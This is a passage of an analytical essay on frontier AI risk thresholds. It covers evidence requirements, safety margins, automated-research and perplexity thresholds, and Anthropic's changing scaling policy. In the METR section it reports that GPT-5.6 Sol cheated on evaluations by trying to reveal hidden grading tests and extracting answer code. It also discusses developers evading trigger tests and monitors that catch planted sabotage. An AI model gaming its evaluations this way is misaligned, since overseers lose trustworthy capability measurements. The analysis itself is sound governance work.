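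The amount of evidence required should depend on how bad each mistake would be. Kaur works this out with odds. Suppose a dangerous model succeeds in 5% of attempts and an acceptable one in 1%. Each failed attempt then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the developer initially thinks the two are equally likely, and releasing a dangerous model would be 10 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, it needs 56 failures in a row. If the release would be 100 times as bad, it needs 112. If the developer is 90% sure beforehand that the model is acceptable, perhaps because the model is much weaker than its predecessor, 59 are enough even when the release would be 100 times as bad.

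Testing for rare harms can require more attempts than any realistic budget allows. Kaur calculates that, with a hundredfold cost ratio and even starting odds, distinguishing a harm rate of 0.01% from one of 0.005% would take about 92,000 tests with no harmful results. A developer shouldn't have to restrict every model for ever because nobody can run that many. It can instead use a relative assessment or, if that is inconclusive, a bottleneck assessment. The Frontier Model Forum says that if the model has the ability that attackers lack, developers may add precautionary safeguards or simulate more of the attack.

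The burden of proof should also depend on the response. "We could not rule it out" is a good reason to restrict access for a month while testing continues, but a much weaker reason to abandon a model permanently.

### When the scoring changes the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

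The model often cheated. In one task, it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools, and the result depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts. Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards when a model's time horizon reaches 24 hours.

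| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Is the estimate above 24 hours? | Is 24 hours ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | No |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure | Yes | No |

A developer that looked only at the estimates could choose its verdict by choosing the scoring rule. If it instead had to show that the model is below 24 hours, the verdict would be the same in all three cases, because none of the results shows this.

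None of the scoring rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since a model that found a shortcut might also have been able to do the work. Counting it as success overstates how well the model would do on a job with no shortcut, although for a cyber threshold the ability to break into the grading system is itself worrying. Excluding the cheating attempts removes much of the data on long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours. It is best to fix the weaknesses in the tasks and run them again. If there is no time for that, the developer should at least apply a scoring rule it announced before testing and also report the results under the other rules.

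METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but the scores came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

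METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave a firmer basis for ruling out a crossing. It put the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The whole interval is below six hours, so it would be easy to conclude that the model had not crossed the hypothetical 24-hour threshold.

### How far below the dangerous level to act

A developer that waits until a model reaches the dangerous level will add its safeguards too late. The safety margin has to cover how much the model could improve before the next test and while the developer puts safeguards in place.

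Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 24 hours. The developer tests every three months and needs another month to install safeguards, so a model that barely passes one test could improve for four months without them. The developer's median forecast is that the time horizon will double in those four months. It sees a 5% chance that the horizon will grow more than fourfold and a 1% chance that it will grow more than eightfold.

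If the developer allows only for the doubling, it will act at 12 hours, and its safeguards will be late about half the time in the worst case, when a model only just passed the last test. To decide whether that is acceptable, it has to compare the cost of safeguards that come too early, such as lost sales and blocked research, with the cost of a period without protection. If both costs grow in proportion to the time, the total expected cost is lowest when

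*chance of being late = cost of a month early / (cost of a month early + cost of a month late)*

If acting a month late is 19 times as bad as acting a month early, the developer should accept a 5% chance of acting late. That means allowing for fourfold growth and acting at 6 hours. If acting a month late is 99 times as bad, the acceptable chance falls to 1% and the developer should act at 3 hours.

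The rule also has to allow for measurement error, which it can do by comparing the trigger with the top of the interval instead of the estimate. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the top was 5 hours 50 minutes, just under the 6-hour trigger but well over the 3-hour one, so the verdict depends on how bad the developer thinks a late response would be. Using pessimistic values for both growth and measurement makes the rule stricter than the nominal 5% or 1%. A simulation that combined the two kinds of uncertainty would allow a somewhat smaller margin.

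More frequent testing also reduces the margin. With monthly tests, the model could improve for only two months without safeguards. If fourfold growth in four months means twofold growth in two, the developer could wait until 12 hours instead of 6 and still have the same 5% chance of being late. It would then have to decide whether eight more tests a year are worthwhile to avoid restricting models earlier than necessary.

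### Precautionary classification

When a developer can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, it can treat the model as though it has, without claiming to have shown this. In 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology, although it said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to that conclusion the night before, based on several days of tests and expert assessments. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, added monitoring and paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the stricter security requirements.

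Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account. This evidence led OpenAI to its final verdict of Critical on 1 September.

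The precaution put stricter controls in place before the verdict, but it delayed parts of Astra's development and release. OpenAI's new monitoring also adds about 20% to the computation needed, Constantin reported, and OpenAI warns that the extra checks may interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend networks.

A precautionary label is also less informative than a firm finding, because "treated as High" covers both a model that is clearly past the threshold and one for which the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Between the two models, the score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from about 41% to about 52%, according to Anterola and colleagues, but the label stayed the same. Once the safeguards are in place, the developer also has less reason to pay for a trial that would settle the question. Without that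 trial, outsiders can't find out whether the threshold is in the right place, and the developer knows less about how close its next model is to the level above.

The developer can limit this loss by publishing one of three verdicts, "shown to be above", "not ruled out" or "ruled out", instead of only saying which safeguards apply. It can also name the test that would settle an unresolved case and set a date for running it. OpenAI did part of this with Astra when it announced the uncertainty and later replaced the provisional verdict with a final one. A laboratory trial with enough participants could also have allowed a final verdict on GPT-5 in biology.

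## Thresholds on the speed and level of general AI progress

A threshold for biological weapons or cyberattacks describes what somebody could do with a model. Developers also have thresholds for automated AI research, in which models do much of the work of building better models. These are harder to write because there is no attacker, victim or attack to split into stages. The harm would come through other risks. Faster progress gives defenders less time to prepare for each new model, so every kind of misuse becomes more dangerous. Anterola and colleagues add that new models might be harder to understand and so easier to lose control of, and that faster progress could concentrate power. In its *Preparedness Framework v2*, OpenAI's stated worry is "new challenges for human control of AI systems".

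Unlike cybercrime, automated AI research has no past cases from which to estimate expected harm. Developers therefore base their thresholds for it on the speed of AI progress, since a large speed-up would worsen all the other risks at once.

### What three developers have promised

| Developer | Progress that counts | Compared with | Duration | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | One generation of improvement in a fifth of the time | 2024 | "several months" | The model causes it |
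| Anthropic, version 3.2, April 2026 | Double the rate, observed or expected | The rate expected without significant AI contributions | One year | It is "plausible" that automation explains a substantial part |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | "Substantially accelerating" progress | "Historical rates" | Blank | The company has used the model to speed up development |

Anthropic has revised its policy since April, but Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, still describes the threshold as a doubling in November.

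OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would have to take about four weeks to meet the threshold. Anthropic illustrates its doubling with a year in which developers use three times as much computation and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double that rate, two such years of progress would happen in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic can also cross its threshold on a forecast, because its policy covers expected as well as observed progress.

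OpenAI's wording has drawn the most criticism. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI doesn't define "generational improvement" or "several months", and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without external evaluators. It also argues that OpenAI would act too late, after about three years' worth of progress. That figure fits if "several months" means seven, since 5 × 7 = 35 months. If it means three, OpenAI would act after 15 months' worth of progress.

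The article proposes that OpenAI halt when a model's 50% time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months. METR has no tasks that long, which makes the threshold harder to check. Anterola and colleagues decided against using time horizons because, by May 2026, METR's test contained only a few tasks that the best models could not complete.

### Five times trend for three months

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a minimum threshold that would fit the wording of all three companies. A developer would cross it if a model made AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The factor of five comes from OpenAI, and three months is one interpretation of OpenAI's "several months".

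They chose three months because it makes OpenAI's threshold equivalent to Anthropic's in one respect. The extra progress from a speed-up is

*extra progress = (speed-up − 1) × duration*

Five times the normal rate for 3 months gives 15 months of progress, which is 12 more than normal. Twice the normal rate for 12 months gives 24 months of progress, also 12 more than normal. The result is the same if ability grows exponentially. With a normal yearly growth rate of *r*, a company that doubles its rate for a year ends up ahead of trend by a factor of

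*e^((2r − r) × 1) = e^r*

and one that runs at five times the rate for a quarter of a year ends up ahead by

*e^((5r − r) × 0.25) = e^r*

But if "several months" means six, OpenAI's threshold allows 24 months of extra progress. The calculation also assumes both companies use the same normal rate of progress. OpenAI compares progress with 2024 alone, while Anthropic's policy up to version 3.0 used 2018 to 2024. If AI improved faster in 2024 than in the years before, OpenAI's threshold is harder to reach than the calculation suggests.

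Even when two thresholds allow the same amount of extra progress, a company can meet one without meeting the other. A company that progresses at five times the trend rate for three months and then returns to trend has made 24 months of progress by the end of the year, so it meets Anthropic's standard as well. A company that doubles its rate meets Anthropic's standard after a year but never reaches five times trend, even if it keeps up that pace for three years and gets 36 months ahead of trend.

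Anterola and colleagues chose the less demanding standard because they wanted a minimum that every company had in effect already accepted. But steady acceleration is at least as plausible as a sudden burst, and their threshold would miss it. A limit on the extra progress itself, such as 12 months' worth beyond the trend within any 12-month period, would cover both.

### Measuring the speed

To apply the threshold, a developer needs a measure of progress, a normal rate and a rule for deciding when progress has departed from that rate. Anterola and colleagues suggest the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models saturate the old ones, so the index can keep rising. Anterola and colleagues take the normal rate from a fixed period, since a moving trend line would allow the same creep as a moving baseline.

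Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently grown by about 15 points a year, or 3.75 points every three months. A company would cross the threshold of five times that pace if its new model scored about 19 points higher than its best model of three months earlier. Anthropic's doubling corresponds to 30 points in a year.

Anterola and colleagues applied the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145. Scores therefore rose at about 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times Anthropic's normal rate of 16.4. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach five times the normal rate.

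The measured rate of progress depends on the starting model. Measured from Opus 4.6, which scored 152 only 61 days earlier, progress to Mythos Preview was 3.3 times as fast as the trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* used this shorter gap and extrapolated from it to a 50% time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview, up from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. On Anterola and colleagues' trend line, the same nine-point gain corresponds to less than seven months of progress.

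### Noise, delay and cause

Anterola and colleagues took the scores from a PDF of the system card and warn that they are imprecise. If each score could be off by two points, the true gain from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview was between 12 and 20 points, and the speed-up was between 2.0 and 3.3 times. A four-point error in the gain is larger than the normal gain for three months, but only about a quarter of the normal gain for a year. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* also points out that Mythos Preview was a single data point.

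Measuring over a longer period reduces noise, but the developer finds out later that it has crossed the threshold. At five times the trend rate, each month of waiting adds five months of normal progress. The measurement also lags because a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help. Anterola and colleagues see this lag as a reason for companies to accept the threshold, since any company that crosses it will probably speed up further. But the lag is a serious drawback for a company that needs time to prepare safeguards.

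Companies could also lower the measured speed by delaying a model's release. Suppose a company gains 20 points in three months, which is 5.3 times a normal rate of 15 points a year. If it releases the model a month later, the measured speed falls to 4 times the normal rate. Using the date when the model finished training would fix this, but outsiders often don't know that date, so Anterola and colleagues suggest external audits.

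It is harder to establish why progress has sped up. Todd suggested that the jump to Mythos Preview might have come from an unusually large increase in training computation that Anthropic couldn't sustain. Evaluators could check whether training computation jumped at the same time, or whether models also improved sharply on tests of AI research.

Anterola and colleagues argue that fast progress may deserve extra safeguards whatever its cause, because the risks of misuse grow either way. This is a good argument for stronger protection against misuse, but the cause still matters for predicting future progress. A jump in spending ends when the money runs out, while AI that speeds up AI research could keep accelerating progress.

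### Has Anthropic's progress doubled?

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research. In May, METR (2026) concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this argument. According to METR, the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey.

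The estimates rose over the following months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". In September, it reported a rise from under 1% in February to 26% in August, with its own models doing the rating. A share of the work can't be converted directly into a speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest as before, research would run about 1.35 times as fast:

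*1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35*

Claude's help with work that people still lead would add to this, but the 26% doesn't include it. The index is therefore evidence that automation is spreading, but it can't show whether progress has doubled.

The best outside measurement comes from METR, which spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported on 5 November that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, so anyone applying the common threshold to public models alone would have missed part of the acceleration.

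METR's overall range, which allows for more kinds of error, is 1.3 to 3 times. Both ranges include 2, so they neither establish nor rule out a doubling. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the figure could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the latest model made them 12 times as productive, because people answered with little effort and faster individuals don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

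METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of it to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. This matters because Anthropic's threshold compares progress with what would have happened without significant help from AI. Suppose progress runs at twice its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI has multiplied it by about 1.7:

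*2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7*

On that reading, the rate of progress would still not have doubled. But AI was probably already helping a little before October 2025. If so, the old rate is too high a baseline, and AI's true effect is larger.

The public can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, took out most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

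Within days, Anthropic issued two statements that seem to conflict. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, it said that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Because the policy uses the word "expect", Anthropic could decide that it had met the threshold before the measurements were conclusive. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already interpreted the policy and METR's report to mean that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

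Anthropic has met its own threshold, but even the top of METR's range, 3 times the trend, is well below the minimum of five times the trend that Anterola and colleagues proposed for everyone.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

A limit on speed doesn't restrict how capable models eventually become. In a post published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed limits on the level of general ability, with perplexity as one of the measures. He asked developers to agree not to pass a limit until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for passing it is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their step-by-step reasoning.

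Perplexity comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Evaluators take text that the model has not seen and look at the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity:

*log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)*

Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. The probabilities below assume that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

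| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Expected future models | 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

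Pachocki argues that this measure has stayed useful while other tests have come and gone. Models had largely saturated the benchmarks of the GPT-3 era by the time of GPT-4, but OpenAI could still compare the models' pretraining. He also expects that AI could start finding major improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for over a year when a model with a score of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results. Pachocki thinks AI research could change just as suddenly.

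Nobody could have predicted these abilities from the scores. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that they would appear at those levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, wrote in a reply quoted by thezvi that "[n]ot one soul upon the Earth predicted" which abilities would appear where. Pachocki expects important new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 because earlier improvements brought such abilities, but he doesn't know what they will be and says that developers may not be testing for them yet.

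### What the score leaves out

Pachocki's caveat about comparing companies' scores is that their test texts and training data differ, but the companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model predicts a word as two tokens, giving each a probability of 50%, while another predicts it as a single token with a probability of 25%. They have predicted the word equally well, but the first scores 0.69 per token and the second 1.39. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o divide text differently, and thezvi notes a concern that the published values may not correct for this.

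Microsoft has shown that models from different companies can be compared when they are tested on the same text, using the same tokens. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model this way on OpenAI's text and got 0.819, close to the result for the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring prediction per byte of text, which would remove the effect of token size.

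OpenAI's own graph shows how much the score misses by leaving out step-by-step reasoning and other improvements made after pretraining. thezvi reads the graph as showing little difference in score between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, so a limit set slightly below GPT-4's score could have let through most of that progress.

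Those flat years also make perplexity a poor measure for a rule based on speed. If the normal rate is calculated from a period with almost no improvement, nearly any later gain is more than five times the trend. Perplexity improved steeply in 2026, but Pachocki attributes most of this to long-term research and investment in computation, and a smaller part to automation. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Thezvi doubts this but says OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of unseen text.

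Pachocki also cautions that no model can reach zero, because part of any text is unpredictable, and that nobody knows where the minimum lies. If the minimum were 0.6, lowering the score from 0.80 to 0.75 would remove a quarter of the avoidable error, while lowering it from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. Equal reductions in the score may therefore bring larger gains in ability as models approach the minimum, and a limit that looks only slightly lower could allow much more capable models.

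Pachocki also concedes that perplexity isn't tied to any particular task, and Google DeepMind researchers add that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. General ability improves over time along with nearly everything else about AI models, so thezvi questions how much of the jump in mathematics was related to perplexity.

Some outsiders still support perplexity thresholds. Cotra calls perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers it better than a compute threshold because much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently, which can also lower perplexity.

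### An exact number with an uncertain link to harm

Suppose developers agreed not to go below 0.70 on a particular text with a particular set of tokens. Two evaluators with access to the same model would almost certainly agree on whether it had crossed that limit, but they might disagree if the threshold were worded as "significantly help". The choice of 0.70 would still be a guess, because the evaluators couldn't explain which harm becomes likely at that number or why the limit isn't 0.72.

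The five-times rule has a similar weakness, since nobody has shown that progress becomes dangerous at five times the trend rate rather than four. But its connection to harm is clearer than that of a perplexity threshold, because faster progress directly reduces the time to build defences. The connection between perplexity and harm depends on abilities that nobody can name yet.

That uncertainty is a good reason to stop and test a model before declaring it dangerous. Developers can measure perplexity during pretraining, before they have decided what to test for, so a limit on it could give early warning of abilities that nobody thought to set a threshold for. A company that reached 0.70 would then have to run a full set of capability tests and show that it could still monitor the model. It would also need a separate trigger for improvements made after pretraining.

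Under such a rule, the condition for going further needs the most precise wording. For its first threshold, OpenAI wants evidence that people can still monitor the models. That condition could require, for example, that monitors catch at least 95% of 500 sabotage attempts that testers planted, with no more than a stated number of false alarms. Such a test would bear directly on human control. OpenAI has not proposed such a figure, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

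## Fixing thresholds in advance or judging case by case

A developer can decide in advance where a threshold lies, which test shows that a model has crossed it, and what happens then. It can also leave any of these to its judgement once it has a model to assess. Anthropic began with tests named in advance and has since moved towards judgement, so its record shows the drawbacks of each approach.

### What an advance commitment buys

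If a developer fixes the test, the passing mark and the response in advance, anyone who learns the score can tell whether the threshold has been crossed. This may be hard when the developer relies on judgement, even for an outsider with access to the company's data. Anthropic's threshold is AI progress accelerating by a factor of 2, and in its risk report of August 2026 it said leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR read the private version and calculated that its figures implied 1.97, Zinner reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Anthropic had set a number, but had not fixed how to measure progress or what to do about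 a result this close.

The November decision that the company had met the threshold is even harder to check, because it rests on forecasts for future models. Such forecasts are among the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

An advance commitment also makes it harder to move a threshold under pressure, which is greatest just before a launch. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for models past its weapons threshold so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from a stolen copy. Anthropic may well be right, but outsiders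 can't tell whether it would have made the change if the old standard had been easy to meet. A ban on changes shortly before a launch would have removed that doubt.

A developer that sets a threshold two years ahead doesn't know whether its own model or a competitor's will reach it first, so it has less reason to choose one that suits itself. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) want governments, academics and civil society to help set AI thresholds, pointing out that food and drug manufacturers aren't allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety.

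Some of the best evidence for advance commitments comes from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post in which Anthropic explains why it loosened its own. The company says the old policy led it to build stronger safeguards, including increasingly accurate filters for dangerous requests and answers, which it developed to meet its standard for weapons risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version.

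### Where fixed tests go wrong

Anthropic also found that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Once its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, it could no longer use them to argue that the risk was low. But the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high, which left the models in what the company calls a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

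Early thresholds can also be set at the wrong level. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain ability to copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, the company concluded that those safeguards weren't necessary at that level. It had also promised to test its models every three months, and found that this schedule led its teams to run tests often instead of improving them.

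The threshold for automated AI research has been especially hard to word. Suppose a chip shortage would halve the pace of progress, but help from AI keeps it where it was. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, so it would meet a threshold based only on that comparison, even though it hasn't sped up. In July 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold to exclude such cases. Progress now has to be double both the fastest sustained pace the company has seen without significant help from AI and the pace it would expect without that help. The trend also has to point towards further acceleration. This was the third wording in under five months, and Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

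A developer that knows which test will trigger expensive safeguards can also train its model to do badly on that test. It might remove papers about the tested viruses from the training data, leaving a model that fails the test but can still help with other viruses. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the developer was evading the test, because removing dangerous material is a sensible precaution when it covers the whole danger. One remedy is for an independent body to write the questions and set the threshold score before training begins, and to keep both from the developer until it has judged the model.

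These are all good reasons to let a developer change its tests, and sometimes its thresholds, but much weaker reasons to leave open what the developer will do once a model crosses a threshold.

### Anthropic's two changes

Anthropic gave up fixed tests in 2024 and its unconditional promise about safeguards in 2026. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives both dates.

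| Version | How Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a threshold | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Tests specified in advance | Not to train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards |
| 2.0, October 2024 | An affirmative case that the model is far enough below the threshold | The same |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Analysis and argument, with no tests named in advance | To pursue its own safety plans, without an unconditional promise to meet the standards it recommends for the industry |

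Anthropic made the 2024 change for practical reasons: a test chosen in advance might miss a new risk or signal danger too early, and the most accurate tests changed so often that it no longer made sense to ask the board to approve each one. In March 2025, the company also dropped a promise to define the tests for its next safety level before it had models at the current one. It retained the promise not to go ahead without safeguards, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens with it.

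The 2026 change ended that promise, largely because of what Anthropic expected others to do. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act as well. But it couldn't make a strong case to them while it was unsure whether its own models had crossed one, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for more capable models might also be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace of development.

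The company considered defining the higher levels so they would be easy to meet, but decided this would go against the spirit of the policy.

Ambiguous tests explain less of this change than Anthropic suggests. When the company was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway, so the promise still worked internally. The promise was hard to keep because of the cost of higher-level safeguards and the prospect of falling behind, and both problems would have remained even with an exact threshold and a perfect test.

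Critics object mostly to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many people had relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. A commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum discussion, recalls Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment and saying that outsiders should hold the company to it.

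*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is more sympathetic. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than making a commitment the company won't keep. GovAI welcomes the new risk reports and published safety goals, although these still rely largely on self-reporting. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

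Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, but Anthropic hasn't yet matched their protection. Both depend on what Anthropic knows about competitors' unreleased models, and it expects that it often won't know enough.

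"Highly capable" means a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic says that it has met this threshold as a company but that its newest model has not. It is therefore unclear whether the promises to delay, or the rule on outside review of risk reports, now apply. Zinner notes that the company is still "evaluating the implications".

Anthropic has since slowed down, but by choice. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. That promise sets no threshold, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees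 no explanation of how the company would know it had reached that point.

### Fixed triggers for a closer look

A developer can fix in advance what triggers an investigation and leave the final decision to judgement. Anthropic did this in 2024 when it turned its threshold for models that copy themselves into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but would not have to apply them at once.

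Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work similarly. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. It thought a version released in the next few months might reach the critical level, so it began preparing its response early. Newman and colleagues welcome the disclosure but object that Google alone chose the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided what to do.

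A threshold that serves as an early warning can be exact because a false alarm does little harm. METR describes Anthropic's threshold for automated research as an early warning, and agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. If crossing the threshold leads only to a review, a developer has less reason to argue over whether 1.97 counts as 2.

For cyberattacks, the trigger could be a model completing one attack in ten attempts on UK AISI's simulated network. The developer would then limit access to vetted customers for 60 days while an outside panel ran more tests and gave written reasons for its verdict. If the panel hadn't reached a verdict by the deadline, the limits would stay in place, so the developer would gain nothing from delay.

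This design still depends on the panel's judgement, but it guarantees that the review happens and that the developer can't release the model widely before the review ends.

### Rules for changing a threshold

A threshold that nobody may change will eventually be wrong, so the policy needs rules for changing it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version and a record of the differences by the day the new version takes effect.

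Changing a threshold shortly before a model's release leaves readers no time to object. A developer could publish changes 60 days before they take effect and judge any model already in testing by the old version. Urgent changes that make a threshold stricter could take effect immediately. Under this rule, the narrower security standard of May 2025 would not have applied to Opus 4.

Published reasons are most useful when readers can compare them with the original wording. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives the company's former safety goals with their original text and dates. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its own weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. The deadline was January 2027, and the company reported that it had met the goal in October.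 Readers can check the claimed result against the February wording, although Anthropic judged its own success.

Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a safety goal merely because it can't meet that goal. The same principle would suit thresholds. A developer could raise a threshold because of new evidence about the danger, but not because its next model is about to cross it.

### Replacing a saturated test

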